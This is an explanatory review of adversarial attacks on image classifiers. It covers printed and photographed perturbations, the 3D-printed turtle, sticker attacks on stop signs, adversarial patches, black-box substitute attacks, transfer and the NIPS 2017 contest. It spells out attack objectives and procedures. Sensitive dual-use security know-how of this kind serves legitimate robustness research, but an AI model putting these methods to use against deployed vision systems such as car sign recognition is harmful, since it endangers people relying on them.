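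This account explains why the weights respond to faint patterns, which the linear account does not. The patterns predict the label, and the contributions of many pixels then add up as Goodfellow and colleagues described. Ilyas and colleagues also connect this account with geometry by showing, in a simplified task with two overlapping clouds of points, that the vulnerability equals a mismatch between the distance measure implied by the data and the one people chose for the budget. A max-norm budget treats all pixels alike, but very small differences along some directions in the data carry a lot of information.

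There are two serious objections. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the faint patterns are useful in the full sense. It argues that if they were as good as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good internal representations from them alone, not just the labels for which an earlier labelling network had selected them. This objection concerns what counts as "useful" and does not refute the finding that a second classifier can learn from perturbations made for the first.

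The other objection is that not every adversarial example works through such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues grant this in a footnote, noting that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can learn nothing that carries over to normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on the distinction and calls these examples adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in one particular set of weights. These bugs show that the features account is incomplete, but they don't weaken Ilyas and colleagues' practical point that a network will stay vulnerable as long as nothing in its training discourages it from using non-robust features.

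The distinction matters most to an attacker who cannot inspect the target model. Separately trained networks tend to learn the same predictive patterns, which is how Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer, where an image made to fool one network also fools another. Two networks have no comparable reason to share a bug, so an image that exploits one in Athalye's copy of Inception v3 may well fail to fool a model with different weights.

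## Do fooling images still work when printed, photographed or turned?

The attacks described so far give the network a file in which every pixel has exactly the value the attacker computed. Outside the computer, the attacker has to work with paper, plastic or stickers. Ink can't reproduce every colour, a lens blurs fine detail, a sensor adds noise, and the camera's distance and angle vary. Rotating the "guacamole" picture by 22.5 degrees was enough to make the network classify it as a cat again, so it was reasonable to suspect that a camera would undo most adversarial examples.

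### An office printer and a phone

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tested whether fooling images still work after being printed and photographed. They altered ImageNet photographs with white-box access to Inception v3 and laid out pairs of clean and altered pictures on sheets with a QR code in each corner. They printed the sheets at 600 dots per inch on a Ricoh office printer and photographed them by hand with a Nexus 5X phone. A program located the codes, straightened the sheet and cut out each picture at its original size. If the program missed a code, they discarded the photograph, which typically removed 3% to 6% of the pictures.

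They deliberately left light, distance and angle uncontrolled so that small disturbances could ruin the perturbations. But they didn't look for difficult conditions. All the photographs show the page from roughly straight ahead in normal indoor light, and the straightening removed much of the remaining tilt.

The researchers ran two tests for each attack and budget. One used 102 random pictures. The other, called the prefiltered test, used 102 pictures on which the attack had already worked before printing. The network had labelled the clean version correctly and the altered version wrongly, giving its top label a probability of at least 80%. An attacker who has the model can make the same selection before printing anything.

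To measure how many attacks the camera undid, Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate. Let $C(x,y)$ be 1 if the network gives picture $x$ the label $y$, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $T$ stand for printing, photographing and cropping. For $n$ pictures $x_k$ with correct labels $y_k$ and altered versions $x'_k$, the rate is

$$D=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(x_k,y_k)\,[1-C(x'_k,y_k)]\;C(T(x'_k),y_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(x_k,y_k)\,[1-C(x'_k,y_k)]}$$

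The destruction rate is the fraction of successful attacks that fail once the altered picture is printed and photographed. An attack succeeds if the classifier labels the clean file correctly and the altered file incorrectly. It fails on paper if the classifier labels the photo of the altered picture correctly. If 60 attacks succeed as files and 15 of them fail on paper, the destruction rate is 25%.

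In the next table, the three accuracy columns give top-1 accuracy on random pictures, and the last two columns give destruction rates.

| Attack | Clean photos | Altered files | Altered photos | Destroyed, random | Destroyed, prefiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, ε = 16 | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Fast, ε = 2 | 65.7% | 35.3% | 54.5% | 61.1% | 49.5% |
| Basic iterative, ε = 16 | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
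| Basic iterative, ε = 2 | 70.7% | 28.4% | 62.6% | 71.7% | 80.8% |
| Least-likely class, ε = 16 | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| Least-likely class, ε = 2 | 71.6% | 20.6% | 68.6% | 82.1% | 93.1% |

Each row comes from a separate sample of at most 102 pictures, so differences of a few points mean little, but the large differences are clear enough. At ε = 16, photographing undid one in eight of the fast method's successes and almost three quarters of the least-likely-class method's.

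The destruction rate makes attacks look more robust than they are, because it counts an attack as surviving whenever the photograph gets a wrong label, even if the camera alone would have caused the error. This happens often, since Inception v3 mislabelled between a fifth and a third of the clean photographs in the table. Comparing accuracy on altered and clean photographs corrects for it. At ε = 16, the fast method lowered accuracy on photographs by 43 points and the least-likely-class method by 11. At ε = 4, the least-likely-class method lowered it by one point, from 76.8% to 75.8%.

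### Why the stronger attack did worse on paper

The least-likely-class attack takes many small steps fitted to exact pixel values. Its pattern is finer than the fast method's and changes some pixels by less than the full ε. Printing and photographing blur the image and add noise, so this finely fitted pattern loses much of the effect that the fast method's coarser, full-strength pattern keeps.

Kurakin and colleagues proposed this explanation and found further evidence for it by applying single transformations by computer to 1,000 pictures altered with ε = 16. Changes of brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the adversarial examples from the fast and basic iterative methods, and fewer than 20% of those from the least-likely-class method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression, which degrade fine detail, were much more damaging and destroyed up to 80% or 90% of the examples from the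 iterative methods.

The prefiltered test supports the same conclusion. Attacks that make the network very confident of a wrong label should survive printing more often, and the fast method did survive more often on the prefiltered pictures than on the random ones, but the iterative attacks survived less often. They seem to reach high confidence through adjustments too delicate for a printer to reproduce.

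The experiment did not measure whether targeted attacks still work when printed. Kurakin and colleagues recorded only whether the classifier gave each photograph the correct label, so a photograph still counted as fooling it if the label changed from the least likely one to another wrong one.

They also did not try to make the pictures keep working after being printed and photographed, so an attacker who took the camera into account could do at least as well.

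### The TensorFlow Camera Demo

Kurakin and colleagues don't say which library ran Inception v3 in their main experiment, but they also tested the TensorFlow Camera Demo, an open-source Android app published with TensorFlow's example code. The app classified whatever the phone's camera was pointed at. When the researchers held several printed pictures in front of the camera, the app recognised a clean picture of a washing machine as a "washer" but gave wrong labels to two altered versions.

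They had computed the alterations on a different network, so this was a black-box attack that relied on transfer. They released a video and repeated the demonstration live at the GeekPwn 2016 security event. They gave no count of successes and failures, so the demonstration shows only that such an attack is possible.

### The objection from distance and angle

Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that physical attacks on cars are largely harmless because a car approaching a stop sign sees it from changing distances and angles. A perturbation works only when it appears at about the right scale in the camera's image. The car takes many pictures on its way to the sign, and if the classifier labels most of them correctly, a majority vote corrects the rest.

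One experiment used 180 photographs of stop signs taken from a car. The researchers altered cropped signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were so small, this was like seeing a real sign from a few metres away. For the fast method, they allowed a change of 51 grey levels, more than three times the largest change allowed in the earlier photo experiment, so that a failure could not be explained by too small a change.

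Their main target was YOLO, an object detector. A detector locates each object in a scene, whereas a classifier gives the whole picture one label. For the basic iterative attack on YOLO, the destruction rate rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres. They then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it reported a sports ball for two frames and a stop sign in all the others.

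This is reasonable evidence that attacks designed for files don't work on a detector in a moving car, but much weaker evidence about classifiers. Lu and colleagues also altered 30 signs to fool VGG16, a standard classifier that they had trained on traffic signs, but they scored the photographs with YOLO. Those figures therefore measure how well the perturbations transfer from a classifier to a detector. YOLO also missed 72% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres in the main test, which left few correct detections for an attack to disrupt.

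One of their own results goes against the idea that distance always helps the defender. When they applied the fast method to VGG16, the destruction rate was 70% at 0.5 metres but only 22% at 1.5 metres. They attributed this to a coarser pattern, which is easier to make out from further away. A pattern may work best at a particular distance, which need not be short.

Lu and colleagues named Darkflow as YOLO's software and didn't mention TensorFlow. They limited their claim to existing attacks and asked whether anyone could construct an example that stayed adversarial under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might become "a curiosity with little practical impact".

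### Optimising for many views at once

Athalye (2017) replied within about a week in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreeing that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. He altered a picture of a cat so that Inception v3 labelled it "desktop computer", but enlarging it by a factor of 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat". That enlargement adds about 0.6 of a pixel to a picture 299 pixels wide. He then optimised the alteration over many random enlargements at once, and the new picture fooled the network at all the sizes he had chosen.

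Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed this into a general method called expectation over transformation. The attacker first chooses a collection $\mathcal T$ of transformations that the picture might undergo, such as turning, shrinking or darkening. Let $\tau$ be a random member of this collection and $t$ the wrong label that the attacker wants. The attack looks for the picture $x'$ that solves

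$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mathcal T}\big[\log p(t\mid \tau(x'))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mathcal T}\big[d(\tau(x'),\tau(x))\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb E$ denotes an average over the transformations. The first term rewards a high probability for the wrong label after the transformation. The second penalises visible change, also measured after the transformation, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers used the L2 norm for $d$, computed in LAB, a colour space where equal distances look about equally different to people.

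The logarithm makes the attack favour pictures that work in every view. Suppose there are only two views. One picture gets the wrong label with a probability of 99% in the first view and 0.1% in the second, so its average logarithm is −3.5. Another gets the wrong label with a probability of 60% in both views, so its average is −0.5. The attack selects the second picture because its average is higher, even though the first does much better in one view.

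Nobody can compute the average over every possible rotation, size and brightness, so the attack estimates it from random samples:

1. Draw a batch of transformations at random.
2. Apply each one to the current picture and run the results through the network.
3. Run backpropagation through the network and through the transformation, down to the pixels of the untransformed picture.
4. Average the gradients, change the picture accordingly and clip it to the valid range.
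5. Draw new transformations and repeat.

Step 3 requires transformations with a usable gradient. This is easy for flat pictures, because turning or resizing them makes each new pixel a weighted sum of old ones. The researchers found that in a simple rendering of a 3D object with fixed pose and lighting, each pixel on the screen is likewise a weighted sum of pixels in the object's texture (the coloured pattern wrapped around its surface), plus a constant. They modified a standard renderer to return these weights and recomputed them for each new pose.

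### Flat pictures, a turtle and a baseball

Athalye and colleagues attacked "TensorFlow's standard pretrained InceptionV3 classifier", which makes this the best-documented TensorFlow case among the early physical attacks. They had white-box access and chose the target labels at random. They measured success by the share of views in which the classifier gave the altered picture or object exactly the target label.

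The test on flat images used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, each altered to get a random wrong label. Every altered image then went through 1,000 new random transformations, including rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, resizing to between 0.9 and 1.4 times the original, shifts, noise, and brightness changes of up to 13 grey levels.

For the 3D test, the researchers used ten computer models, including a barrel, a dog, a sofa and a taxi, and gave each one 20 target labels. They tested each of the 200 objects in 100 random poses, allowing any rotation. They also had a turtle and a baseball printed on a commercial colour 3D printer and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it.

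| Test | Unaltered, correct label | Altered, correct label | Altered, target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat pictures | 70.0% | 0.9% | 96.4% |
| 200 simulated 3D objects | 68.8% | 1.1% | 83.4% |
| Printed turtle, target "rifle" | 100% | 2% | 82% |
| Printed baseball, target "espresso" | 100% | 10% | 59% |

Inception v3 labelled the unaltered flat pictures correctly in 70.0% of the transformed views, compared with its ordinary ImageNet accuracy of 78.0%, so turning and resizing caused errors even without an attacker. The success rate counts only views that received the target label. This keeps those errors out, because unaltered pictures received the target label in 0.01% of views.

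Results for the simulated objects varied widely around the 83.4% average. Most of the 200 objects fooled the network from nearly every side, but some did much worse. Fooling the network with real prints was harder still. Even a good colour 3D printer reproduced colours inaccurately, and the error differed between prints. The researchers therefore added random colour errors, camera noise and stronger lighting changes to the transformations, without modelling the printer in detail.

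The network's other errors were often close to the target label. When it didn't label the turtle a rifle, its next most common labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle". It often labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". The alteration had evidently moved the objects so far into the region of the wrong label and its neighbours that a slightly different view seldom restored the right label.

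labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), the announcement by the researchers' group, described the turtle as a "rifle" at every viewpoint. The count of 82 photographs in 100 is more modest. It also comes from just two objects, photographed from positions that the researchers chose as they walked, so it can't say how often a newly printed object would work.

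Athalye and colleagues report that a picture generally needs a larger perturbation to withstand more kinds of transformation, and that 3D objects need larger perturbations than flat pictures. Some of their changes were invisible and others were noticeable, but a person could still recognise every object. They set no fixed ε, so their success rates are not directly comparable with those for ε = 16, where the changes may differ in size. The method does not guarantee success for views outside the chosen collection of transformations.

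Even so, the turtle refutes the general form of the objection by Lu and colleagues, because it shows that an attacker can plan for changes in view. Such changes defeat attacks that aren't designed for them.

### Stickers on road signs, a microwave and a mug

A replica made on a 3D printer is of little use against a sign that already stands at a junction. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered existing objects, mostly with stickers. Their method, robust physical perturbations or RP2, also averages over many views:

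$$\min_{\delta}\ \lambda\|M\delta\|_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb E_{x_i\sim X^V}\big[\mathcal L(\theta,\,x_i+\tau_i(M\delta),\,t)\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change, $M$ is a mask that limits it to part of the object, $x_i$ is one of many views of the object, and $\tau_i$ is the adjustment that makes the change follow the object's position in that view. The last term is the average loss for the target label.

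NPS is a "non-printability score". For each colour in the sticker, the distances to all the colours the printer can produce are multiplied together, and the score is the sum of these products. If a colour is printable, one of its distances is zero, so its product is zero. By lowering the score, the optimiser moves the sticker towards colours that will print as planned.

The mask determines where the stickers go. To find a good place, Eykholt and colleagues first ran the search over the whole sign but penalised the sum of all changes, which favours altering a few pixels strongly. The pixels that changed most marked the weak spots. The researchers then placed a graffiti-like mask over those areas, to keep the stickers inconspicuous, and ran the search again.

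They used views from real photographs as well as artificial transformations, because they thought artificial transformations alone might miss physical effects. Athalye and colleagues objected that taking many photographs for each adversarial example takes a lot of work, and that the approach doesn't extend to solid objects seen from all sides. The turtle suggests that rough artificial transformations can be enough, at least indoors.

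Eykholt and colleagues trained and attacked two small road-sign classifiers, with white-box access to both. LISA-CNN recognised 17 American signs with 91% accuracy, and GTSRB-CNN recognised German signs, plus the American stop sign, with 95.7% accuracy. They also attacked the standard Inception v3. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the altered object the target label and gave the unaltered object, seen from the same position, the correct label.

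| Object and alteration | Classifier | Target label | Success from fixed positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, faint pattern on a poster | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 |
| Stop sign, graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 |
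| Right-turn sign, altered arrow on a poster | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 |
| Microwave, one sticker | Inception v3 | Phone | 9 of 10 |
| Coffee mug, one sticker | Inception v3 | Cash machine | 10 of 14 |

The sign tests covered distances from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and angles of up to 60 degrees. The researchers also drove towards the stop sign at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth video frame. The abstract stickers produced the target label in 84.8% of the frames for LISA-CNN and 87.5% for GTSRB-CNN. Lu and colleagues had suggested a majority vote over frames as a safeguard, but it would have given the wrong label here.

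Distance still had an effect, though not always in the same direction. The graffiti stickers failed in four of the five positions at 5 feet but worked in every position from 15 feet outwards. The mug's sticker worked at every position up to 20 inches, and all four failures came at 24 inches or more, where Inception v3 usually output "pitcher". The network's probability for "phone" on the microwave fell from 78% at 2 feet to 31% at 20 feet. Lu and colleagues were right that such patterns depend on scale, but a pattern can work over a wide range of distances.

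The experiments don't fully test what a real car would face, because Eykholt and colleagues cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it as it had when the attack was designed. When they cropped at random instead, the average targeted success of the abstract stickers fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, although 90% and 100% of the pictures still got a wrong label. A car must also find the sign before it can classify it. In October 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued that detectors withstood these signs. Two months later, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), by three of the same researchers, reported physical examples that fooled them.

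None of the sticker results is confirmed to come from a TensorFlow model. Eykholt and colleagues took LISA-CNN's design from CleverHans, a library of attacks and defences, and did not name a framework for the other two networks. The Inception v3 results are still relevant to TensorFlow users, who can download the same architecture, but the tests used only one microwave and one mug.

### A patch for any scene

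The stickers on the microwave suit one object. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a printed patch that an attacker can put next to any object. They dropped the limit on the size of the change altogether and replaced part of the picture outright:

$$\hat q=\arg\max_{q}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim X,\ \tau\sim\mathcal T,\ l\sim L}\big[\log p(t\mid A(q,x,l,\tau))\big]$$

The operator $A$ turns and resizes the patch $q$ according to $\tau$ and pastes it into photograph $x$ at position $l$. This extends expectation over transformation by also averaging over different photographs. A patch that depended on a particular background would score badly, so the optimiser finds one that works almost anywhere.

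Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch exploits how classifiers are trained. A training photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent object. A toaster patch, for instance, presents the features of a toaster more strongly than a real toaster does. This explanation fits the finding that a plain photograph of a toaster, pasted in as a control, was far less effective than the patch.

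"Adversarial Patch" describes a single patch computed against five ImageNet networks together, including Inception v3. In a black-box version, the patch was computed against four of the networks and tested on the fifth. For each test, the patch was pasted at random positions into 400 random photographs, and this was repeated for different patch sizes. The patch kept much of its effect even when disguised as a tie-dye peace sign.

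There is less evidence from physical tests. With a banana and a notebook on a table, VGG16 returned "banana" with a probability of 97%. With the printed patch beside the banana, it returned "toaster" with 99%. The researchers reported only this scene and a video, and gave no success rate for printed patches. They advised readers to keep the patch within 20 degrees of upright. They also tried the patch on Demitasse, another developer's image-recognition app, where it had some effect only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They thought this might be because they hadn't adjusted the colours for printing. They didn't say which framework the five networks or the app used.

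Patches are useful to attackers because only one expert has to compute the patch. Anyone else can then print and use it without the model or a photograph of the scene.

### Physical tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to fool classifiers with physical objects, mostly traffic signs. The framework used in each of the following tests is unknown, so they can't be counted as TensorFlow cases, but they provide more recent evidence of when such attacks work.

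Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, designed patches that follow the edge of a traffic sign and leave its number or symbol uncovered, so that drivers are less likely to notice them. The highest success rate in their experiments was about 90%. They also report that printed patches stayed effective when photographed from various distances and angles.

*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), a paper on attacks that imitate natural damage, points out that attacks using light or shadow often need particular lighting and surroundings. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) tests an attack that uses patterns printed on transparent projector film, at about ten US cents each. In a car park with an average brightness of 1,000 lux, about that of an overcast day, the attack's success rates in four scenarios were 90%, 80%, 100% and 100%. Direct sunlight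 is many times brighter, so these rates don't show how well the attack would work in it.

A projector can also cast an adversarial pattern onto an object. According to *CAPAA* (2025), patterns tuned to one classifier often fail on others and are usually designed for one camera position. To address this, *CAPAA* combines the gradients of several classifiers and allows for changes in camera pose, much as Brown and colleagues did with five networks in 2017.

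Few studies vary these conditions systematically. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports 81 runs with different projector strengths, ambient light, distances and angles. The angle had a moderate effect on how much the attack lowered the program's confidence. However, the target was a version of YOLO, so the result may not carry over to classifiers. *AdvScene* (May 2026) still described the evaluation of physical attacks as limited.

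*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) reports the most recent test. The researchers trained sign classifiers to match each image with a written description of its sign, such as a red octagon that means stop. They used no adversarial examples in training. In simulated tests, RP2 patches made for a GTSRB-CNN classifier reduced the accuracy of four newer networks with ordinary training from 96–99% on clean signs to 50–67%. Training with the written descriptions raised accuracy under attack by two to five points.

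MohajerAnsari and colleagues also tested changes in lighting, again designed to fool GTSRB-CNN. Computer-generated shadows lowered the accuracy of the four ordinary networks to between 57% and 71%, and artificial glare resembling sunlight or headlights lowered it to between 71% and 76%. Training with descriptions raised accuracy by 3 to 13 points under shadow and by 1 to 4 points under glare. These figures all come from benchmark images, not signs on a road.

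## Can an attacker succeed without access to the model?

The turtle and the road-sign stickers came from white-box attacks. Someone who uploads a picture to a web service sees only the output and can't run backpropagation through the model behind it. That attacker can either compute an adversarial example on a substitute model and rely on it transferring to the target, as in the demonstration with the TensorFlow Camera Demo, or send the target many slightly different pictures and estimate the gradient from the outputs.

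### A substitute trained on the target's labels

If the target recognises ordinary objects, a pretrained ImageNet network can serve as the substitute. For a more unusual task the attacker has to train one, which normally takes a large set of labelled pictures. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that the target can supply the labels. Their attacker knows neither the target's structure nor its training data, sees only the winning label, and proceeds as follows:

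1. Collect a few pictures of the right kind, such as ten of each handwritten digit.
2. Send them to the target and record the labels.
3. Train a substitute network on the pictures with these labels.
4. Make a new picture from each old one by moving every pixel value a fixed step up or down.
5. Add the new pictures to the set and return to step 2.

The substitute's gradient determines the direction of the move in step 4:

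$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\lambda\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{\tilde y}(x)\big)$$

Here $\tilde y$ is the label the target gave $x$, $F_{\tilde y}$ is the substitute's output for that label, and $\lambda$ is the step size. The formula looks like the fast gradient sign method, but at this stage the attacker uses it to choose new pictures to label rather than to fool a model. The substitute's output changes quickly in this direction, so the attacker needs more labels there for the substitute to copy the target's borders. When Papernot and colleagues chose the new pictures with random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn. Each round doubles the set, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds.

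The researchers tried the attack on MetaMind, an online service that automatically trained networks on a customer's data. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and got access to a network with 94.97% accuracy, whose design was hidden from them. They started training one substitute model with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It reached only 67% accuracy on the MNIST test set, yet MetaMind's network mislabelled 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it. A substitute that started from 150 MNIST digits raised the mislabelling rate to 84.24%.

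Those rates cover all 10,000 test digits, including the roughly 5% that the network would have misclassified without an attack. The attack budget was also very large. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 grey levels, although people could still read the digits.

Papernot and colleagues also attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google, which mislabelled 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial examples, respectively. The Google model ran on the Cloud Prediction API, which let users train models on their own data and was separate from Google's ready-made image recognition. All these attacks were untargeted.

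### What makes an image transfer

A substitute doesn't have to be accurate. When Papernot and colleagues ran a test on traffic signs, adversarial examples from a substitute with 60% accuracy transferred at least about as well as those from substitutes with 71%.

The design of an attacker's substitute model affects how often inputs crafted on it also fool the target. Papernot and colleagues trained nine substitutes for one digit classifier and changed each pixel by up to ε = 0.4 on a 0-to-1 scale. Between 43% and 76% of the crafted inputs transferred, depending on the substitute. The best substitute had the same architecture as the target, and removing the convolutional layers, which scan a picture with small filters, reduced transfer the most. Papernot and colleagues call the effect of architecture limited, but a 33-point range is not small. Increasing ε had a larger effect. In another of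 their digit tests, raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the transfer rate from 22% to 85%.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares many attacks on ImageNet networks under the same conditions. The researchers computed adversarial examples on ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, with ε = 16, and tested them on other networks. The table shows the attack success rate, the share of 1,000 altered images that received any wrong label. ViT is a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes a picture as a sequence of small patches. The framework is unknown, so the networks may not have run in TensorFlow.

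| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | MobileNetV2 | Inception v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 49.2% | 48.2% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| Basic iterative | 99.6% | 33.6% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| Basic iterative with momentum | 99.9% | 53.4% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| GRA, a later gradient-based attack | 97.5% | 83.5% | 81.9% | 46.3% |

The basic iterative method fools ResNet-50 almost every time, but its images fool other networks less often than images made in a single step. Its pattern is fitted too closely to one network's weights to transfer well, just as it is too finely fitted to work well when printed.

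Momentum reduces this overfitting. Instead of following only the latest gradient, the attack keeps a running total $g$ of all the gradients so far, each divided by the sum of its absolute values:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_x\mathcal L(\theta,x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x\mathcal L(\theta,x_t,y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\}$$

The constant $\mu$ sets how much of the old total to keep. Suppose the scaled slopes for one pixel value in three successive steps are 5, 4 and −2. The basic iterative method moves the value up, up and then down. With $\mu=1$, the running totals are 5, 9 and 7, so the value moves up all three times. The brief reversal, which may be peculiar to the substitute model, doesn't change the direction.

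Attacking several substitutes at once also helps, because a pattern that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one. In Yerkebulan Berdibekov's test for the contest described below, 42.5% of adversarial examples made on Inception v3 alone fooled Inception v4, compared with 80.6% of those made on seven networks.

Targeted attacks transfer much less well. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier attack on the commercial image service Clarifai in which only 18% of the targeted examples transferred, even though the attackers used an ensemble. Different networks may all misclassify an altered image of a dog but give it different wrong labels.

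### The NIPS 2017 contest

Researchers who test their own attack or defence have little reason to look for its weak points. Google Brain, then a Google AI research group, therefore organised a contest for the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference. Independent teams attacked each other's classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results.

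The baseline defence was an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, a relative of Inception v3 that anyone could download from TensorFlow's website. The runner-up in both attack tracks used a TensorFlow function to distort images. The contest therefore involved TensorFlow at least in part, but the framework of most entries is unknown.

Teams could enter an untargeted attack, a targeted attack or a defence. They submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 new images that the teams had never seen. For each batch of 100 images, the organisers set ε at random to 4, 8, 12 or 16 grey levels. A program had 500 seconds per batch. The attacks couldn't query the defences, so they depended entirely on transfer. With $D$ the set of defences, $N$ the number of images and $y_k$ the correct label of image $I_k$, an untargeted attack $a$ scored

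$$\frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d\in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[\,d(a(I_k))\ne y_k\,\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the defence $d$ gave a wrong label and 0 otherwise, so the score is the average share of images mislabelled. Targeted attacks scored only when the defence returned the target label, and defences scored when they labelled images correctly. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which introduced the baseline defence, reports that it labelled 97.9% of the clean test images correctly, so ordinary errors hardly affected the results.

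The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. After the contest, the organisers also computed each entry's worst-case score, which was an attack's score against the defence that resisted it best, or a defence's score against the attack that damaged it most.

| Entry | Average score | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack, first place | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| Untargeted attack, second place | 77.7% | 34.1% |
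| Untargeted baseline (fast gradient sign) | 34.6% | 1.7% |
| Targeted attack, first place | 40.2% | 0% |
| Defence, first place | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Defence, 24th place | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Baseline defence | 77.3% | 1.9% |

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. Its untargeted attack was the momentum method, which the team also described in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017). The attack took ten steps with $\mu=1$ against a fixed weighted average of the logits from eight networks, four of them adversarially trained.

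The runner-up, Sangxia Huang, added small random changes of perspective at each step, much like expectation over transformation. At ε = 16, his examples fooled an ordinary Inception v4, which he had not used in the attack, 91.7% of the time. They fooled two adversarially trained versions of Inception v3 less often, 62.8% and 58.1% of the time.

The fourth-placed team trained a separate network to turn clean pictures into adversarial ones. The network learned to cancel fine textures and add a pattern like jigsaw pieces, which made classifiers label the images "jigsaw puzzle".

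TSAIL's defence was a denoiser, a network that estimates the perturbation and subtracts it before classification. The team trained it to make the classifier's internal values for the cleaned picture match those for the original. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) adds that the contest entry averaged the logits of four pretrained networks, each with its own denoiser, and that training used 14 kinds of attack. The second-place defence randomly resized and padded each picture and averaged the predictions over 30 versions.

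Kurakin and colleagues concluded from the 95.3% that practical systems may reach a reasonable level of robustness against black-box attacks. The worst case is a better guide to security than the average, because a real attacker would choose the most effective attack available. The winning defence labelled fewer than one image in eight correctly against one of the contest's attacks. Even the defence with the best worst-case result failed on 46% of the images in that case.

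The 40.2% for the best targeted attack probably overstates targeted transfer. TSAIL saw no targeted transfer in its own tests, so it attacked several widely used public networks. Many of its successes may have been against defences built on those same networks. That would be closer to grey-box knowledge, which also matters for phone apps built on a public parent model.

### Adversarially trained networks as substitutes

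Adversarial training makes a network harder to attack directly, but it may also make that network more useful for attacking others. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) tested this with 36 standard architectures, using the pretrained weights from TensorFlow's model zoo and training a second version of each on adversarial examples with ε = 2.

The transfer test used four small networks as substitutes (DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny/16) and eight larger ones as targets, all in both versions. The attack, momentum integrated gradients, altered 2,000 ImageNet validation images with ε = 16. It averages gradients over copies of each image at different brightness levels and keeps a running total of the results. The table shows average accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means better transfer. The averages in the top row are calculated from the individual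 accuracies in the paper.

| Source of the adversarial examples | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary substitutes | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained substitutes | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained substitutes have the largest advantage against adversarially trained targets. They lowered the accuracy of these targets by 51 points, while ordinary substitutes lowered it by 16. Against ordinary targets, the advantage averaged six points. It was larger for MobileNetV2, whose ordinary version left ordinary targets with 40% accuracy and whose adversarially trained version left them with 28%.

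Awad and colleagues attribute the result to the image features each network uses. In a picture of an ostrich, their adversarially trained DenseNet121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. Many networks use an ostrich's shape, so a perturbation that disrupts it should affect many of them. The explanation is plausible, but a few example pictures are weak evidence for it.

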